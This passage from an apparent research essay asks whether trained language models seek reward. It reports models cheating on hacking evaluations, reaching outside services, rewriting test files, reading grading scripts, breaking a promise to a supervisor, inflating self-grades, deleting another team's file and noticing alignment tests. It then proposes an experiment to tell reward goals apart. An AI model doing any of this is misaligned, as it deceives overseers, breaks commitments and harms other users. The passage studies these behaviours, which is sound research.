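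If the model is right, the current mix of tests, rubrics, reward models and measures of speed would favor a desire for something all the tasks share, rather than for fast kernels or correct dates. But the tasks share every link of the reward chain, so this variety would favor a desire for some part of the reward process without favoring any particular part.

Researchers who expect reward-seeking have different referents in mind. Højmark and colleagues use the term for a model that acts on what it believes its grader rewards, and they count a monitor that watches the model after training as a grader. Redwood Research points out that PPO limits how far each action can affect an update, so actions in the same episode can have slightly different incentives. This might favor an AI that wants a high return for its current action over one that wants a high score for the episode. Redwood finds this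 less plausible if each action is a single token (the fragment of text a language model produces at each step), because the AI would have to work out so many separate goals.

After training, developers also test models and retrain or discard the ones that behave badly. The behavioral selection essay argues that this selection works against an AI that openly pursues reward, since honest tests would expose it. The models that remain may have the motives developers intended if the tests are good, but otherwise they may include AIs that want to influence the deployed model, or that want power later and hide it. Two AIs that differed only in whether they wanted the signal or the counter would probably both pass or both fail such tests.

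In a comment on *Physics of RL*, the author says the essay makes no claim about how an AI would think of reward. The AI could think of it as what the grader wants, what will update its weights, or the number in a particular memory location. All three count as reward-seeking in the essay's model, and the equations treat them identically.

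## What do experiments on language models show?

Language models have cheated on tests, edited test files and searched for the code that grades them. A model might do these things because it wants reward and they can raise its score, or because it wants to finish the task in front of it and they are the shortest route. An experiment supports reward-seeking only if these two explanations predict different behavior, and few experiments meet that standard.

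### Cheating to get the answer

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on tests of five leading models on computer hacking tasks. All five cheated, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). The Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives the details. In each test, the model had to find a "flag", a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system, without leaving the scope of the task or breaking its rules. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1 percent), and Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, at 7.8 percent.

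The models searched the internet for published solutions, attacked machines that weren't targets, and probed the testing software for leaked answers. In one run, a configuration error had made the task impossible, but the model kept trying and eventually ran code that contacted internet services outside the institute's systems. In most of these cases the model was trying to get the flag, which comes before every link in the reward chain. A model would look for the flag whether it wanted a high score or just wanted to find the flag.

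The safety company Gray Swan tests for a broader range of misbehavior. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had a rate of 4.1 percent, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

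These rates combine acts on different links. Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared storage area did so by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. The agent wrongly ignored the other team, but nothing about this mistake suggests an interest in reward.

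Other models have tried to learn how they would be graded. Højmark and colleagues report that METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden set of tests. Some versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved partway through training, opened the grading script or searched for it in up to a third of attempts on tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking. The scoring code is closer to the reward, but here the models only read it. A programmer who wanted to know exactly what a vague assignment required might do the same.

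Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeking model might eventually try to seize the reward process, citing a 2024 study of reward tampering by Carson Denison and others and a 2025 study of reward hacking by Monte MacDiarmid and others. They cite the second study as evidence that rewarding a model for overt hacks also makes it misbehave more in unfamiliar situations. InternetUA mentions a similar result from Anthropic in August 2026. A model that has learned to cheat may well behave worse in general, but we can't tell from this whether it wants reward, much less whether it wants a signal or a counter.

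### Following tests when nobody mentions a reward

The coding model might special-case the ten test dates because it wants a score of 1.0, or because it thinks the tests define what the program should do. *When Specifications Conflict* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows how common the second reason could be.

The researchers wrote documentation and visible tests for 67 short programming problems, making the two call for different behavior. For the date bug, the documentation would put the day first and the tests would put the month first. They ran each problem four ways, so that each behavior appeared sometimes in the documentation and sometimes in the tests. They then ran the model's program on separate checks to see which behavior the model had chosen.

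Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small model, followed the tests 16.5 percent of the time, compared with 94.0 percent for Kimi K3 and 97.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. The conflict was between two descriptions of the task, and neither came with a promise of reward. If a model follows a faulty test 97 percent of the time in this setting, then seeing it follow one during training is weak evidence that it wants a high score.

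This doesn't rule out reward-seeking, because training may have taught the stronger models that tests usually determine the grade. A test is an example of an input and its correct output. When the same researchers gave models mathematical problems in which a written description conflicted with a list of such examples, the models followed the description 77.8 percent of the time. Strong models may rely on examples more in programming because that is where following examples has been rewarded. But more capable models also relied more on examples in the mathematical problems, so their ability to work out a rule from examples could explain much of the difference between stronger and weaker models.

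### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The best evidence for reward-seeking comes from a study by Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research. They changed what a model believed its grader wanted and measured how its behavior changed. A model that aims only to write a working program should ignore a grader's punctuation preferences.

The researchers could have put the grader's preferences in the prompt, but a capable model may recognize this as a test and choose whatever it thinks they want to see. This was a serious problem with GPT-5.5. When the user's message described the conflict, the model shifted toward the grader's preference by 40 percentage points against the users' preference and by 19 against that of OpenAI's leadership. After the researchers added one line hinting at a hidden test, it instead shifted away from the grader's preference,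 by 5 and 9 points respectively.

So the researchers fine-tuned the models on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides, news articles and transcripts of meetings. The documents described what various people and systems preferred, but never showed an AI acting on those preferences. One copy of a model might learn that OpenAI's automatic grader favors list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the Python programming language, while users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy would learn the reverse. The measurement compares the two:

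gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader favors them and users favor loops − rate of comprehensions when the grader favors loops and users favor comprehensions

The opposing preference is necessary because a model told only what the grader likes might reasonably infer that users like comprehensions too. This happened in earlier trials. One model learned from invented documents that European law required comprehensions, concluded that OpenAI's leadership must support the law, and used comprehensions to please the leadership.

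To check the method, they trained one model to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, then used the method to try to tell which was which. On short Python tasks, it worked for all three. For example, the model trained to please the grader favored the grader over the users by a gap of 81 points. On the other three sets of tasks, however, the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly toward the grader. The original model, gpt-oss-120b, already leaned this way, and the extra training may have been too weak to overcome it. A single gap is therefore harder to interpret than a change in the gap between two versions of the same model.

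The main experiment compared four versions of o3 from different stages of a training run meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each version, covering three matters of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. The grader's influence, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew as training went on. The gaps changed little when the grader wasn't one of the two parties, so the later versions hadn't simply become more obedient to everyone.

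Another experiment tested whether the model would keep a promise, a more serious matter than coding style. To get the access it needed for a task, the model had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, but it couldn't finish the task without that tool. The table shows how often the earliest and latest versions of the model broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
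|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 for the late version and by about 2 for the early version.

The 9 percent is the more informative figure, because a model that simply wanted to finish the task would break its promise whatever the grader rewarded. The late version usually left the task unfinished if it believed that the grader valued honesty, even though it had also learned that its developers wanted the task done. Reading about honesty might make any model more honest, and it seemed to do so for the early version. But both copies of the late version had read about honesty and about finishing tasks, and they differed only in which of the two they had learned the grader wanted and which the developers wanted.

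So the desire to pass the task doesn't explain this result, unless "pass" means whatever the grader approves of. It is harder to rule out that a model might defer to the grader as a good judge of code, since some of the invented documents presented the grader's preferences as a mark of expertise. This could explain the choice of comprehensions, but it is less convincing for a broken promise, because the grader's view has no obvious bearing on what the supervisor is owed.

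In a simpler trial, a user asked for an odd number, but data attached to the request indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The late version of o3 gave an even number. In another trial, a model added irrelevant text processing to its program because a grading file in its workspace checked for it. The researchers chose these examples for their clarity, so they don't show how often models behave this way. Across all the tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking, the early and late versions took an action aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent of attempts. These tests found no consistent increase over training, unlike the comparison based on invented documents.

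### From editing tests to pleasing graders

Redwood Research supplied two models that had learned during training to cheat by rewriting the files that contained their tests. Everitt and colleagues would call this reward tampering. But each model might have learned only a useful trick, without developing a general interest in what graders want.

Højmark and colleagues found that, on the choice between comprehensions and loops, learning to cheat raised the average gap in the grader's favor from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. None of the invented documents mentioned test files, and a habit of rewriting test files wouldn't change how a model builds a list. In gpt-oss-120b, at least, the training seems to have strengthened a broader tendency to do what the grader wants. The model rewrote test files during training and acted on its beliefs about the grader's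 opinion afterwards, which suggests that changing the files hadn't become a goal in itself.

A model can also think about its grader without trying to please it. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI use the word "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's story. According to 钟's Chinese report *你的AI在干活还是在刷分？* (2026), o3 remarked that the task looked like an alignment test in 2 percent of its answers on such tests at one point in training, and in 20.6 percent at a later point. A model that notices a test might use the knowledge to get a better grade, or ignore it and do the work properly. Metagaming therefore shows that the idea of a grader is available to the model, but not what the model does with it. In the original argument, Turner doubted that the idea would be available to AIs early in training.

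Some evidence comes from models' internal representations. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 represents tasks that are easy to hack differently from tasks that are hard to hack. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training, so the representation was contributing to the score. But a model could use such a representation as a means to some other end, just as a student who wants to become a doctor thinks about what the examiner is looking for.

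Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their measurement does not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to avoid retraining or gain influence later. Only the first kind of model is reward-seeking in the sense that matters for its behavior after takeover. The paper's evidence about o3 also comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks.

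### Does the number itself matter?

All these models acted on tests, grading scripts or beliefs about a grader. An AI that valued a counter would instead care about the number in it. Two groups of researchers have studied whether language models respond to reward numbers in their prompts and reached different conclusions.

In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) had a model attempt a task repeatedly. Before each new attempt, the model saw all its earlier answers and the numerical reward each had received. Its answers improved from round to round, even when the same model assigned the rewards. The researchers concluded that language models can optimize a numerical reward without any change to their weights.

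Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, ran the control needed to test this conclusion. Using six models and four benchmarks, they reversed the rewards so that the worst answers scored highest, replaced them with random numbers, or removed them. The models improved about as much as they did with the real rewards, even when told to reason about the rewards, so the rewards can't explain much of the improvement. Scrambled or corrupted versions of the earlier attempts also worked as well as real ones.

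This is mild evidence against the idea that current models want any number labeled "reward". It is only mild because a number in a prompt has no effect on training, so a model that wanted its real reward would have no reason to care about it. The late version of o3, which was very sensitive to its beliefs about a grader, might ignore such a number entirely.

Africa and Ting's models graded their own summaries, and training used those grades. The models gave themselves near-perfect grades even though the summaries were hardly ever accurate, so a wish to do the task well can't explain the grades. But the models may only have picked up a habit of giving high grades, since training would have reinforced that habit whether or not they had any goals.

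A model may also keep an internal estimate of how well it is doing. *The Value Axis* (2026) describes a pattern of activity in the small model Qwen3-8B that tracks whether its current attempt is likely to succeed. The researchers found the pattern by having the model guess hidden rules, such as "include a dash", and telling it only whether it was right. The pattern also distinguished correct code from code with bugs. When the researchers artificially strengthened the pattern, the model became more confident and justified its code less, for example by writing fewer comments. An AI could come to value such a pattern for its own sake, but there is no sign that Qwen3-8B does, and the pattern appears to serve as a guide for its work.

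### A test that could separate the referents

None of these experiments distinguishes among the signal, the counter, the episode's score and the ever larger number as possible goals. Satisfying the grader raises all four, so even the late version of o3 could have been seeking any one of them, or none.

Researchers have distinguished between goals before by training an agent where the goals coincide and then testing it where they differ. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a game-playing agent seemed to be pursuing a coin at the right end of the level, but when researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right instead of collecting it. A similar experiment could use a fresh copy of the coding model in a sealed environment. After every attempt, the model would see a panel with a light that stays on while the reward message arrives, the number in the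 reward register, the count of scored steps and a list of saved records. In training, good work would improve all four.

The researchers would then stop updating the weights. After the model wrote a patch that scored a perfect 1, they would offer it a choice between two of the following changes.

| Offer | What changes | What stays the same | Which AI would want it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the number | The register goes from 1 to 10 | One message, step and record | One that wants a larger number |
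| Prolong the signal | The message lasts ten minutes instead of one | The register stays at 1 | One that values the signal |
| Extend the episode | Nine more steps, each worth 1 | The register shows the average, still 1, and the messages last one minute in total | One that wants the highest total for the episode |
| Copy the record | Nine more registers hold a 1 | The original register and the episode | One that values every record |
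| Lock the record | Nobody can overwrite the register | Every number | One that wants its own register to stay full |
| Repair the program | A fault that no test covers disappears | Everything about the reward | One that wants working software |

If the model consistently prefers the last offer, it cares more about the program than about any of these forms of reward.

Some offers would need follow-up questions, because an AI that wants a larger number might extend the episode to raise the total from 1 to 10. The researchers could then offer it either ten steps worth 1 each or one step worth 10. The totals are equal, so an AI that wants a high total would have no preference, while one that cares about the number in the register would prefer the single step, where the average per step is 10 rather than 1.

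Experimenters could test whether there is a highest value the AI wants by offering it larger and larger ones. After raising the register to 10, they would offer to raise it to 1,000, then to 3.4 × 10³⁸, the most a standard 32-bit register can hold, and then offer a longer register. An AI that wanted the original register to be full should lose interest at that limit, while an AI that always prefers a larger number would also take the longer register.

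If an offer has no drawback, the model's choice shows which option it prefers but not how strongly. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) describes a game that adds a drawback to one option. The model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, but picking 3 also brings a "pain penalty" whose stated intensity varies. The prompt tells the model to maximize points, so choosing 3 may only show that it follows instructions. In the new test, the researchers would give no such goal, and the drawback would be tedious work, such as checking 10, 100 or 1,000 lines of a log. They would not use a points penalty because that would itself be a change in reward.

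A capable model might guess the purpose of offers like these, as GPT-5.5 did with simpler ones. To make this harder, the researchers could use invented documents again. One copy of the model would learn that an amber button prolongs the signal and a teal button copies the record, and another copy would learn the opposite. If both copies press amber, they are probably choosing by color. Six offers make 15 pairs, so the test needs 30 fine-tuned copies, two for each pair. Højmark and colleagues used about 20 million words and word fragments of training text per copy, and at that rate 30 copies would need about 600 million.

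With 300 trials per copy, chance could move a gap by about 8 points either way. Højmark and colleagues also found that results varied by 4 to 6 points across five nearly identical fine-tuning runs, so a gap of less than about 10 points would mean little. Before testing an ordinary model, the researchers should train a separate model to value each item in the table and check that the test can identify what each one values. Otherwise, if a model were indifferent to every offer, the documents might only have failed to teach it what the buttons do.

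The panel could also give a model desires it wouldn't otherwise have, because ordinary coding models never see the signal or the register. Researchers could measure this by training some copies with the full panel, some with only one item on it and some with no panel. If the copies without a panel always repaired the program and the others gave something up to keep the light on, the panel would have produced the desire for a signal.
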